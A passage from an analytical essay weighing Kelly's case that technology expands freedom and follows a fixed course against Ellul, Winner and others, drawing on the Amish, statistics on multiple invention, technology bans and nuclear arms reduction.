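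Kelly concedes that some migrants had little choice because world markets made their coffee worthless, mines poisoned their land, tractors replaced them or loggers cut down their forest. He thinks most migrants went willingly, but he gives no figures to separate them from those who had to go. He also considers whether advertising and the media have duped people into wanting technology, and replies that the people least exposed to the media are often the most eager for technology. This fits poorly with his earlier explanation that villagers want to leave because television, radio and films have shown them what is possible, though the villagers may still be right about what they saw.

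Kelly's most convincing evidence comes from the activist Kavita Ramdas, who said that all a woman can do in a village is obey her husband and relatives, pound millet and sing. In town she can get a job, start a business and educate her children. A woman who moves there gains options, as Kelly says, but she also escapes the rule of her relatives. Ellul and Winner could welcome that escape without accepting Kelly's idea of freedom. Her case is also a serious problem for anyone who thinks that people had more control over their lives before modern technology, because in many villages only some people had that control.

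Migration is weaker evidence about technology as a whole, because each family chooses between the village and the city as they are, after other people have built the roads, bought the tractors and set the price of coffee. Given only those two options, a family can reasonably prefer the city and still wish that all this had happened differently.

### Options that become compulsory

Kaczynski's best argument is that a new technology may be optional at first but does not necessarily stay optional, because it can change society until people have to use it. Kelly concedes this. Vaccination, sewage treatment and traffic lights were once optional, and authorities now require them. No law requires anyone to own a car, but as more people drive, money moves away from public transport, buses get worse, and more people need cars.

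Kelly writes that this would be "a type of noose" if the total gain in possibilities did not exceed the loss. His defence therefore depends on adding up the possibilities that each technology opens and closes, but he never does this. He admits that people usually weigh benefits and drawbacks without putting them into words, and that they often fail to see the drawbacks. He still concludes that we freely choose technology and accept the drawbacks. But someone who has to buy a car because the bus has stopped running has not freely chosen it, even if drivers as a group have more places to go than before.

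Kelly writes that technology's ability to alter us now exceeds our ability to alter technology. David Nye, reviewing Kelly's book for American Scientist, asked why anyone should expect their choices to expand if the machinery is taking over. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because people can gain options without gaining any say in what those options are, as when a restaurant lengthens its menu without consulting its customers. Kelly would count the added options as more freedom, while Winner would ask who chose them.

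### Three ideas of freedom

For Ellul, freedom means ruling oneself, so someone who can choose among a thousand products may still be unfree if they cannot stop buying. This idea explains why he was so uneasy in prosperous, well-planned Stockholm. Its weakness is that outsiders can always claim to know that contented people are unfree, as Ellul did with satisfied factory workers.

Winner is more concerned with whether people have a say in the arrangements they share. The Berkeley speech that first suggested his subject ended with a message to the people who ran the machine and the people who owned it. In the preface to *Autonomous Technology*, Winner drew from it the lesson that people may have to fight to change an institution for which they feel considerable affection. People who demand a say in how a university or a power company is run normally expect it to go on existing, whereas Kaczynski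 wanted industrial society to end.

Kelly measures freedom by the number of options open to people. He adopts a rule from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "Always act to increase the number of choices." This makes him unusually alert to poverty, because poor people have so few options. But he also extends the idea far beyond people, citing physicists and mathematicians who attribute free will to subatomic particles. He says that a search engine exercises choice when it picks a page from about a trillion documents. On his view, a car that parks itself adds to the free choice in the world, whereas Ellul would have seen it as taking one more decision away from the driver.

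Kelly's comparison of Kaczynski's shack with his prison cell shows the difficulty of measuring freedom by counting options. He says the cell is larger, cleaner and warmer, with a toilet, free food and a much better library, yet hardly anybody would call the prisoner freer. Kelly could answer that the prisoner has lost other options, such as going for a walk, that matter more than the library. That is surely right, but he would then have to explain why some options matter more than others. The obvious reason is that a prisoner cannot decide how to spend his day, and being able to decide that is close to what Ellul meant by freedom.

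### The car under each idea

Suppose a town has shops and workplaces within walking distance of most homes, and a decent bus service. Over thirty years most households buy cars, the shops move to the ring road, and the bus company cuts its routes.

Kelly would count the places people can now reach. Drivers have gained jobs, friends and beaches that were once too far away. Children, many old people and anyone too poor to run a car have lost shops and buses. A surveyor could measure this by counting the jobs each group can reach within an hour. The total could well be positive, but that would not help a widow without a licence get to the doctor.

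Ellul would ask whether the drivers could do without their cars. If they must drive to earn a living, and must earn more to pay for the car, they are bound by a necessity their grandparents did not face. Their enjoyment of driving would not change his view. But the grandparents could not easily leave a bad employer who owned the only factory within walking distance, and the car may have ended that dependence. People can gain self-rule in one part of life and lose it in another, so it is very hard to say whether the town is freer overall.

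Winner cares whether the residents had any say before the buses disappeared. They could have voted for more parking and still been free in his sense, because he cares about how they decide, not only the result. They could also have kept the buses and had fewer places to drive to. The obvious objection is that one vote among fifty thousand gives a resident very little control, and a majority of drivers might outvote the widow every time.

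Winner's idea is the most useful of the three here because the town's problem is shared. No resident can buy a bus network, and detachment will not bring the shops back. His idea would be less useful for something like a television, which a household can switch off. Kelly's idea works best when a new option leaves the old ones in place, as a cheap antibiotic does.

### Better information or better politics

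Kelly agrees that people often judge technology badly, but his remedy is more technology. He wants tools that track how people use their devices, record where manufactured goods come from, and count the cost of pollution honestly. He thinks people could then see what they were giving up and would embrace technology knowingly. Ellul would have called such tools techniques of the second degree.

Winner had rejected a similar hope more than thirty years earlier. In the introduction to *Autonomous Technology*, he complained that researchers kept linking some technology to some social change, declaring that the technology could do great good or great evil, and leaving mankind to decide which. He doubted that people would know what to do with better data, because they had almost nowhere to discuss the practical and political choices it concerned. The same objection applies to Kelly's proposal.

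Kelly's tools would still do some good. When most people agree that something is harmful, as they did about lead in petrol, measuring it helps them act. But better measurements will not settle whether a town should be convenient for drivers or pedestrians, since the two groups want different things.

Kelly supports regulation once scientists agree about a danger, so Morozov exaggerates Kelly's policies when he calls him a conservative who wants the technium left alone. The description fits Kelly's tone better. Kelly advises people to align themselves with technology's direction, and he calls the rejection of technology as a whole "a brand of self-hatred". Someone who sees critics this way will find it harder to notice when they are right about a particular machine.

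### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian people living mostly in the rural United States, decide as communities which technologies to accept. Kelly visited them several times and found that they were not opposed to technology in general. Their strictest groups, the Old Order, answer "not yet" by default. A member who wants to try something asks the bishop, who may agree on condition that the member gives it up if it hurts him or others. The neighbours then watch how it affects his family and the community. Kelly estimates that the Amish adopt inventions about fifty years after other Americans.

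The Amish judge a technology by whether it strengthens family and community and keeps them separate from the outside world. When cars appeared, they noticed that drivers went sightseeing on Sundays instead of visiting relatives or the sick. The Old Order therefore refuses to own cars, but its members hire vans with outside drivers to get to work. They also avoid the public electricity grid. In one furniture workshop, Kelly found a huge diesel engine that compressed air to run the saws and sanders, and Amish mechanics convert kitchen blenders and sewing machines to run on air too. Amish farmers plant genetically modified corn because its stalks break less often, so they don't have to go into debt to buy modern harvesters.

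Amish practice is good evidence against Ellul's claim that people automatically adopt the most efficient method. Some Amish groups allow a diesel engine to power a threshing machine but insist that horses pull it through the field, which no engineer would recommend. The Amish have not lost out by refusing efficient methods, since their population grows by about 4 per cent a year. Ellul might have replied that they prove his other point, that people can resist technique if they hold something else sacred. That would have been a fair reply, because Amish rules rest on religion, and Kelly admits that the Amish often have no logical reason for them.

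The Amish also come closer than anyone else to carrying out Winner's proposal that groups should disconnect a technology and study the result. Some of them began using credit cards, and several farmers ran up debts that their families had to help repay, so the elders banned the cards. Instead of banning the telephone, they had neighbours share one in a hut at the end of a drive, where people could make necessary calls but were less likely to gossip. When Kelly wrote, they had not yet decided about mobile phones, which several members already carried.

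It is less clear that this makes each member free in Winner's sense. Bishops and elders have the last word, and Kelly describes the community's support for its rules as "bordering on social coercion". Schooling ends after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, and girls can expect to become homemakers. Teenagers may live like other Americans for a few years before they decide whether to join the church. An Amish friend told Kelly that only two or three of his 300 or so friends had left, and even they had joined another strict church. Many who stayed are no doubt happy, but leaving would also be hard for somebody with eight years of school whose whole family belongs to the church.

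Kelly believes that the Amish are more content than he is, and admires them for it, but he objects that they do little to widen other people's options. They do not mine the metal in their tools, make their solar panels or train their own doctors. If everyone lived as they do, he argues, nobody would invent the things that they eventually borrow. This is true, but it is an objection only to the particular rules the Amish have chosen. A society that wanted mines, universities and new medicines could still choose as a community, judging each technology by agreed standards and dropping the ones that failed.

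Size is a bigger obstacle. Kelly argues, as Reagle noted in his review, that humanity as a whole cannot wait fifty years to see how a technology works out for others, because there would be no others to watch. The Amish partly avoid this by letting one member try a technology first, and a large country could let one district do the same. But the Amish agree in advance on what would count as a reason to stop, and Kelly had not found any larger, more varied society that did.

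## Whether technology follows a fixed course

The Amish can wait fifty years to adopt an invention because someone else will make it first. Kelly thinks someone was always going to invent it. If he is right, a society can choose how to use new technology but has little say over which inventions appear, or in what order.

Kelly admits that proving technology follows a fixed course would require running history again to see whether the same inventions appeared in roughly the same order. He offers three kinds of evidence instead. Different people have often made the same invention independently, continents with little contact went through similar sequences of invention, and some modern technologies improve along paths that are hard to stop or divert.

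### Inventions made more than once

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently between 1420 and 1901. In 1922 they published a list of 148. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and six claimed to have run the first electric railway. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, though nobody can know of it in advance.

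Robert Merton, who wrote the foreword to Ellul's book, argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. What they pay attention to depends partly on social needs, so on his account a society has some influence over what its scientists find. He also noted that many people had come up with this theory independently.

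Merton had gone further in 1961, in a paper that drew on 264 cases. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so discoveries made only once need a special explanation. One explanation is that people stop working on a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, wrote that he had dropped a set of questions because several other authors had begun to follow the same line. Any count of repeated discoveries will miss people like Hadamard. But Merton's hypothesis is also very hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that someone else would have made the same discovery if they hadn't heard about it first.

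The case for inventions looks just as strong at first. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) argued that nearly all major inventions came from gradual improvement by several people working at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed for the telephone on the same day. Lemley's explanations are mostly practical. If batteries suddenly become cheap, many people will think of making portable versions of plug-in devices, and the thirteenth step of a process is likely to come soon after the twelfth. Howells and Katznelson disputed his histories. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), he replied that they had examined only four of his 33 inventions and agreed with him about two of those. This is a reasonable defence of his general pattern, but he had picked famous inventions, and their fame may have attracted the rivals.

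Kelly also cites figures he credits to the economist Adam Jaffe. In 45 per cent of near-simultaneous patent disputes, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent within a year. These figures show that rivals tend to finish close together, but they don't measure how often inventors have rivals, because they cover only disputes, and every dispute involves a rival.

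*How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy's review of the research, uses a better comparison. Until 2013, the US patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first when two people applied to patent substantially the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. Over a similar period, inventors filed about 6.3 million applications that led to patents, so only about 0.02 per cent ended in such a contest. This surely understates how often inventions are repeated, since many people who learn they have lost a race never apply, but it is still far lower than Kelly's figures suggest.

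### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of repeated discoveries, including Ogburn and Thomas's, and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently of one another, such as mutations along a chromosome. Kelly took this as a sign that inventors are almost interchangeable, and that great ones discover more only because they make more attempts. Lord Kelvin, for instance, took part in 30 simultaneous discoveries.

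But a lottery also has prizes that nobody wins. Suppose that each possible device attracts λ independent inventors on average. Under a Poisson distribution, the share of devices with exactly *k* inventors is λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. With an average of one inventor per device, the shares are:

| Independent inventors | Share of all possible devices | Share of devices that somebody invents |
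|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| One | 37% | 58% |
| Two | 18% | 29% |
| Three or more | 8% | 13% |

In this imaginary world, chance would leave more than a third of the possible devices uninvented. A historian would have no record of those, and she would find that 42 per cent of known inventions had more than one inventor, so she might well conclude that invention was inevitable. For invention to be close to certain, the average number of inventors per device has to be much higher. With an average of three, people would miss 5 per cent of the devices, and with five they would miss less than 1 per cent.

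The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of the same possibility, but that only about one in ten gets through each later stage: working out how to do it, settling the details, building something reliable, and persuading the world to adopt it. Kelly drew this as a pyramid with 10,000 people at the top and one at the bottom, and concluded that someone was 100 per cent likely to get the light bulb adopted. But if 10,000 people each have an independent chance of one in 10,000, the average number of successes is one, and the chance that nobody succeeds is 37 per cent. Kelly could reply that the chances aren't independent, since others would have kept trying if Edison had failed. The bulb's history makes this plausible, because at least 23 people had made incandescent bulbs before Edison, but the pyramid doesn't establish it.

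The Poisson distribution may not fit the data anyway. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) re-examined Merton's and Simonton's cases and 880 cases from a database of protein structures. They also searched for repeated breakthroughs in scientific papers, using a measure of how far a new paper displaces the one it cites most. In all four sets, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. Li, Lin and Wu still agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable in the right conditions.

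Their result can also support the opposite view. A long tail suggests that people crowd around some problems and neglect others, which makes it more likely that a discovery goes unmade. Suppose that half of all possible devices attract 1.9 inventors on average and the other half only 0.1. The average is still one, but now 53 per cent of devices go uninvented, most of them in the neglected half.

Their method for scientific papers has other problems. They treat Franklin and Gosling's paper on DNA as an independent counterpart to Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that a single missing citation can move the displacement measure from one end of its scale to the other. The measure can also hide a simultaneous discovery completely if one of the papers cites the other.

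### How many discoveries have a backup

Chance may decide who makes a discovery first, but that might not matter much if somebody else would soon have made it. Kelly thinks the best evidence for this comes from scientists. In a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, more than 60 per cent of American academic scientists said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once.

Clancy notes that only 1.2 per cent of respondents to the same survey said a rival had already beaten them on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. This fits the survey's other answer, because a scientist who carries out 40 projects at that risk has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once. Being beaten is therefore a normal part of a career, even though most projects have no rival about to finish. Structural biologists, who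 work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see who was working on the same thing. In that field, the rate of being beaten was 2.9 per cent.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. He notes that this treats all ideas alike, though they differ. The protein group that attracted the most work had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and proteins that more than one team solved later received more citations. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being published each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is only 12 per cent.

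This fits what professional inventors told Kelly. Jay Walker, who runs an invention laboratory, said that somebody had probably already thought of every tool he came up with in a crowded field such as e-commerce. About a third of his ideas for games overlapped with earlier inventions. The discoveries most likely never to be made are therefore those whose importance nobody can see beforehand. Lemley notes that true one-off inventions often result from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

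Wars give a rougher test, because they cut scientists off from one another. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy reports that the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields in Moscow that Americans hardly worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked every American who might know the answer, when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

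That is good evidence that a particular teacher and student can change what a country knows for decades. But the sudden arrival of Soviet work did not transform American mathematics, since neither the number of papers nor their citations changed much. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the Iron Curtain, or that people on both sides had found them.

Most people who made the same discovery at the same time were not isolated from each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes how Newton and Leibniz reached calculus from the same concepts and tools of the late seventeenth century. Their agreement is evidence that European mathematicians were likely to develop calculus once they had those concepts and tools, but not that Europe had to reach that stage. Testing whether a longer course of development is fixed requires comparing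 societies that had been separated for much longer.

### The same order on separate continents

Some distant societies had remarkably similar technology. Hunters in both the Amazon and Borneo used blowguns, padded their darts with fibre, tipped them with a poison that did not spoil the meat, and held the tube with both hands close to the mouth while moving the far end in small circles. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 such parallels between the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including reed boats and counting boards. According to Kelly, the current view is that people invented agriculture six times.

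Kelly wanted to know whether inventions also came in the same order. He used the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in three Old World regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. With a statistician's help, he found that the order matched with a coefficient of 0.93 across the three Old World regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 is a perfect match. He concluded that technology develops in the same direction "anytime it happens".

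If Kelly's coefficient of 0.93 is an ordinary rank correlation, it could mean only that simple things came long before complicated ones everywhere. Suppose that 52 innovations fall into four eras of 13, and that the eras always come in the same order but the order within each era is random. Pairs of such sequences would still have an average rank correlation of 0.94. Kelly's result would therefore agree with his claim about rough order, but the order within each era could still vary greatly.

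Much of the order is also a matter of logic, since people need blades before they can make axes and thread before they can weave. Kelly's more interesting cases have no obvious reason behind them. He says, for example, that metalwork always follows pottery, but people around the North American Great Lakes hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there made pots. The rule may hold for smelting, but there the reason is that smelting needs the kind of heat that potters had learned to produce.

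The regions may not have been independent either. Africa, Europe and Asia are joined by land, and Kelly says that innovations in prehistory might have spread a few miles a year. At two miles a year, an idea would cover 6,000 miles in 3,000 years, a short time in a record that goes back tens of thousands of years. The Americas are a much better test because they were cut off for longer, although the first Americans brought skills from Asia. The match gets weaker when Kelly adds the Americas.

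American Scientist's reviewer asked why the Maya, Aztecs and Incas never developed the wheel if Kelly's sequence of technologies is inevitable. Archaeologists have found small wheeled figures in ancient Mexico, so people there had thought of the wheel, but they had no oxen or horses to pull a cart. The idea appeared again, as Kelly would predict, but it did not change transport there as it did in Europe and Asia.

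### Trends that are hard to derail

Kelly's third kind of evidence is steady improvement. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. Kelly gives similar curves for disk storage, the cost of solar power and DNA sequencing. Some of these trends had continued for years before anyone named them, so they can't all be explained by companies trying to meet a famous target.

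Even so, Moore said that his law "is really about economics". Chip makers planned years ahead, assuming that rivals would keep to the curve, and each company spent what it took not to fall behind. It is very hard for one firm to leave a trend like that, but the trend depends on customers who will pay for the next step. Kelly also charts the rising top speeds of vehicles. Passenger jets followed that trend until about 1960 and then stopped getting faster, apart from Concorde and its Soviet counterpart, which few airlines wanted. Engineers knew how to build faster airliners, but airlines cared more about fuel and noise.

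The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a trend of this kind in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. American missiles became much more accurate over several decades. MacKenzie found that people had worked hard to bring this about, although it was easy to see it as the natural course of the technology. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT promoted ever more precise instruments. The Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which takes great accuracy. The Navy at first planned to aim its submarine missiles at cities, which takes less. Airlines used related equipment to navigate, and once it was accurate enough, its makers concentrated on making it cheaper and more reliable.

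The same basic technology improved in different directions for different customers, which is strong evidence against a built-in tendency towards accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the arms race could have gone another way, because both superpowers had reasons to want accurate missiles and each was watching the other.

### Bicycles and the people who chose them

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a more general argument in a 1984 essay, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. They thought historians should stop treating the successful design as the obvious one. Their main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s, different groups saw the high-wheeled penny-farthing as two different machines. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous. Many women and older men thought it unsafe, and women also had to consider what they could wear on it.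 The penny-farthing seems like a clumsy step toward the modern machine with two equal wheels only in hindsight.

Pinch and Bijker used the term *interpretative flexibility* to mean that groups disagree about what an artefact is for and therefore about whether it works. They called the end of this disagreement *closure*. Closure can happen without anybody winning the original argument, as it did with the air-filled tyre. John Boyd Dunlop developed the tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration much of a problem and thought the tyre looked ridiculous, but they adopted it to go faster after riders who used it began to win races. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle took about nineteen years to settle into its familiar form.

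The history of the bicycle is excellent evidence that people did not choose its design by a single measure of efficiency, which is a problem for Ellul but less of one for Kelly. Once a chain and gears allowed a safer bicycle with small wheels to go as fast as one with a large wheel, the safer design was likely to appeal to nearly everyone, and much the same bicycle did spread around the world. People can argue about a design for twenty years and still settle on the one that engineers elsewhere would have chosen. Showing that the outcome was open would require an example of a country that settled on a different design.

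Winner answered this school in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He agreed that its case studies helped correct crude determinism but thought they paid too little attention to people who never got a say. Pinch and Bijker told researchers to identify the "relevant social groups" and study how they negotiated. Winner asked who decides which groups are relevant. A machine can affect people who had no part in its design, such as the California farmworkers who lost their jobs to the tomato harvester. Powerful groups also keep some possibilities off the agenda, so they are never negotiated. He also complained that these scholars lost interest once a design had settled, which is when most people have to start living with it.

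The criticism is not entirely fair to the bicycle study, which counted women among the relevant groups even though few of them rode penny-farthings. A careful researcher could also add excluded groups to any other study. But Winner was right that it is easy to confuse a technology that could have turned out differently with one that people in general had a say in. Somebody had a choice, but it may have been only a few engineers and financiers.

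### Systems that harden with age

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that determinists and their critics were describing different stages of the same process. Society shapes a technological system while it is young, and the system increasingly shapes society as it grows. He called this *technological momentum*. A large system acquires trained staff, specialized equipment, investors, suppliers and laws, which make its direction hard to change.

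Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983) compared how several cities adopted electricity. Engineers in all of them had access to much the same international knowledge, but for decades each city's politics had a large effect on who supplied the power, how cheaply, and on what scale. In Chicago, Samuel Insull built up a large centralized utility. London, where local authorities guarded their independence, ended up with dozens of small suppliers using different voltages and frequencies.

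Hughes used the German chemical industry to show how a technological system becomes harder to change. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia by combining gases at very high pressure. After the war the company had experts and equipment without enough work, so it applied the same methods to wood alcohol and then to making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s the company, now part of IG Farben, had spent heavily on synthetic petrol that cost far more than imported oil. In December 1933 it signed an agreement in which the Nazi government guaranteed the price. Hughes argued that momentum helps explain why the company wanted that agreement.

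This resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, since the company looked for purposes that suited the means it had. Hughes adds that systems become harder to change as they age. He also leaves more room for change, because he distinguishes momentum from autonomy and holds that a large enough shock can redirect even an old system. However, his theory doesn't give an age at which a system stops being open, so it is more useful for explaining why an industry is inflexible than for predicting when a young one will become so. It also doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility, since IG Farben's managers could have written off the money.

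### Capability, timing and design

The best single case for judging these arguments is the effort to release nuclear energy during the Second World War. The physicist Spencer Weart compared the teams involved, most of which worked in secret from one another. Six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and three places in the United States, independently derived the four-factor formula, which helps physicists calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. A Japanese team came close. Kelly reasonably says that if one team had failed to find the formula, five others would have.

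Kelly has a good case that technology follows a fixed course at the level of general capabilities, provided that many well-equipped people are looking for the same thing. That was true of electric light, and of nuclear energy once physicists had published the discovery of fission. The case is much less clear for capabilities that few people are looking for. The record of past inventions can't settle the matter, because it leaves out anything that everyone missed.

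Timing is less fixed. Two German physicists in Paris made a transistor about two months after Bell Labs did, so when several teams are racing, removing the winner may hardly change the date. But Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thought the world would have waited at least ten more years for relativity without Einstein. Li and colleagues, who believe that breakthroughs are inevitable, still say that funding and infrastructure shape how and when they happen. The nuclear teams finished close together partly because they had all started from the same discovery and because governments at war were paying several of them to hurry.

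The detailed design is the most open of the three, and the choice of design sometimes has little to do with how well it works. Lemley describes how James Watt's patents pushed rival engineers towards a higher-pressure steam engine, which turned out to be more practical. Under different patent law, they could have worked on a different engine.

Differences in detail can matter a great deal. Weart's six teams used different notation for the formula, made different assumptions and varied in how much importance they gave it. Four treated it mainly as theory, while two built it into their experiments. One of those two went on to make the bomb.

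## Whether societies can refuse, delay or correct a technology

Physicists in six places could derive the same nuclear formula, but governments still had to decide whether to build bombs, how many to keep, and whether to give them up. Kelly thinks societies seldom refuse a technology for long. His main evidence is the survey of bans that led him to oppose moratoriums on nanotechnology and gene therapy.

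### Kelly's survey of bans

Kelly looked for every official injunction against a specific technology issued by a nation, religious group or whole culture in the last 1,000 years. He found about 40, including bans on crossbows, bathtubs, blood transfusions and the internet. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's abandonment of ocean-going exploration ships for about 300 years, but the scribes' guild in Paris kept printing out of the city for only 20 years. Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter. He concluded that technologies can be "postponed but not stopped".

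Some of the data are shaky. Kelly's book says that Japan outlawed guns for three centuries, but his earlier blog post *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006) says one. A bigger problem is that he plotted only bans that had ended, which excluded any long modern ban. He and Michele McGinnis gathered the data in 2004, so a ban that began in 1900 could appear on the chart only if it had lasted 104 years or less, and one that began in 1980 only if it had lasted 24 years or less.

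This cutoff could produce the whole trend by itself. Suppose that bans have always lasted 100 years on average, and that a ban has the same chance of ending each year, however old it is. Among bans that began *T* years before 2004, those that had ended by 2004 would have lasted an average of *m* − *T* ÷ (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1) years, where *m* is the true average of 100 years.

| Year the bans began | Average length of those that had ended by 2004 | Share still in force, and so left out |
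|---|---|---|
| 1604 | 93 years | 2% |
| 1804 | 69 years | 14% |
| 1904 | 42 years | 37% |
| 1954 | 23 years | 61% |
| 1984 | 10 years | 82% |

Bans never get shorter in this example, but plotting them as Kelly did would make them appear to shrink from 93 years to 10. Real bans may still have become shorter, since products now go out of date faster, but his chart can't show whether they have. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients survive. They solve it by keeping living patients in the data, as people who have survived at least so many years, and Kelly could have done the same with bans still in force.

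The length of a ban is also a poor guide to whether it worked. Pope Innocent II's church council banned the crossbow in 1139, and Kelly says the ban lasted 50 years, but he quotes a historian who says that armies kept using crossbows throughout. Kelly also says that most bans last little longer than an accepted technology normally takes to become obsolete. He sees this as a sign that bans are weak, but a ban on a weapon has completely succeeded if it holds until the weapon is obsolete.

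Kelly's other argument is that a technology banned in one place flourishes somewhere else. Florence, for instance, forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in 1299, while the rest of Italy took them up. He adds that nuclear power was growing by 2 per cent a year worldwide although some countries prohibited it. That growth didn't last, and the world's reactors generated about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006. Kelly is still right that a local ban can't deal with a global danger, though it can be enough for people who only want to avoid living next to a reactor.

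### Technologies that nobody pursued

Kelly counted technologies that societies had deliberately given up, so he left out any that people considered but never built. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation. In an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, he argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were never built get little attention. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, wanted a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

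It is often hard to tell whether people refused a technology or decided that it wouldn't work. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries explain the outcome at least as well. He accepts that cost, infighting and doubts about feasibility account for many of his cases, and finds real moral concern or fear of risks in only a few.

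AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, set a stricter test. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for cases in which somebody expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. It has studied three cases and draws lessons from them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

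One is geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The group estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most experiments. This shows that a small scientific community can have a lot of influence early on, but that its restraint can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

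Nuclear power shows that a delay can last longer than anyone planned. Plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to slow construction. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers were slower to make them cheaper and safer, and the high cost then discouraged new orders. Kelly assumes that a postponed technology stays the same until the ban ends, but it may fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

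The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The people who approve trials have good reason to be cautious, since the public will blame them if a volunteer dies but will hardly notice if they turn down a useful trial.

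These cases don't prove that companies or governments resisted a huge temptation. A drug company would have kept only a small part of the value of ending the pandemic sooner, and an electricity company can't charge people for cleaner air. AI Impacts considers this the strongest reason to doubt its cases.

### Nuclear weapons

Kelly thought nuclear weapons, whose stockpile was shrinking, were the only technology the world seemed to be succeeding in giving up. He put the peak at 65,000 warheads in 1986, while L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* puts it at more than 70,000. By January 2026 there were 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

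That is a fall of more than 80 per cent, but the decline has almost stopped. According to the country figures in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), the number of retired warheads fell by 185 in a year, while the number that armed forces could use rose by 131, to 9,745, so the total fell by only 54. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that usable warheads have increased for nine years in a row. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon, which would make the world total rise.

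The early cuts were relatively easy because the two superpowers had far more warheads than they had a use for. They could scrap most of them and still destroy each other.

Restraint has worked better in limiting how many countries have the bomb. By Maas's count, governments began or considered 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them.

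Several things made this possible. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and few countries could supply the equipment to make either. The plants are large and hard to hide, which helps inspectors and spy satellites find them. Many countries that could have afforded a bomb also had an ally that promised to protect them, so they had less reason to want one. But these obstacles did not stop North Korea, a poor and isolated country whose government badly wanted the bomb and which now has about 60 warheads. If countries in Europe and East Asia lose confidence in their allies, they will have more reason to want a bomb, even though uranium will be no easier to enrich.

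### Ozone-destroying chemicals

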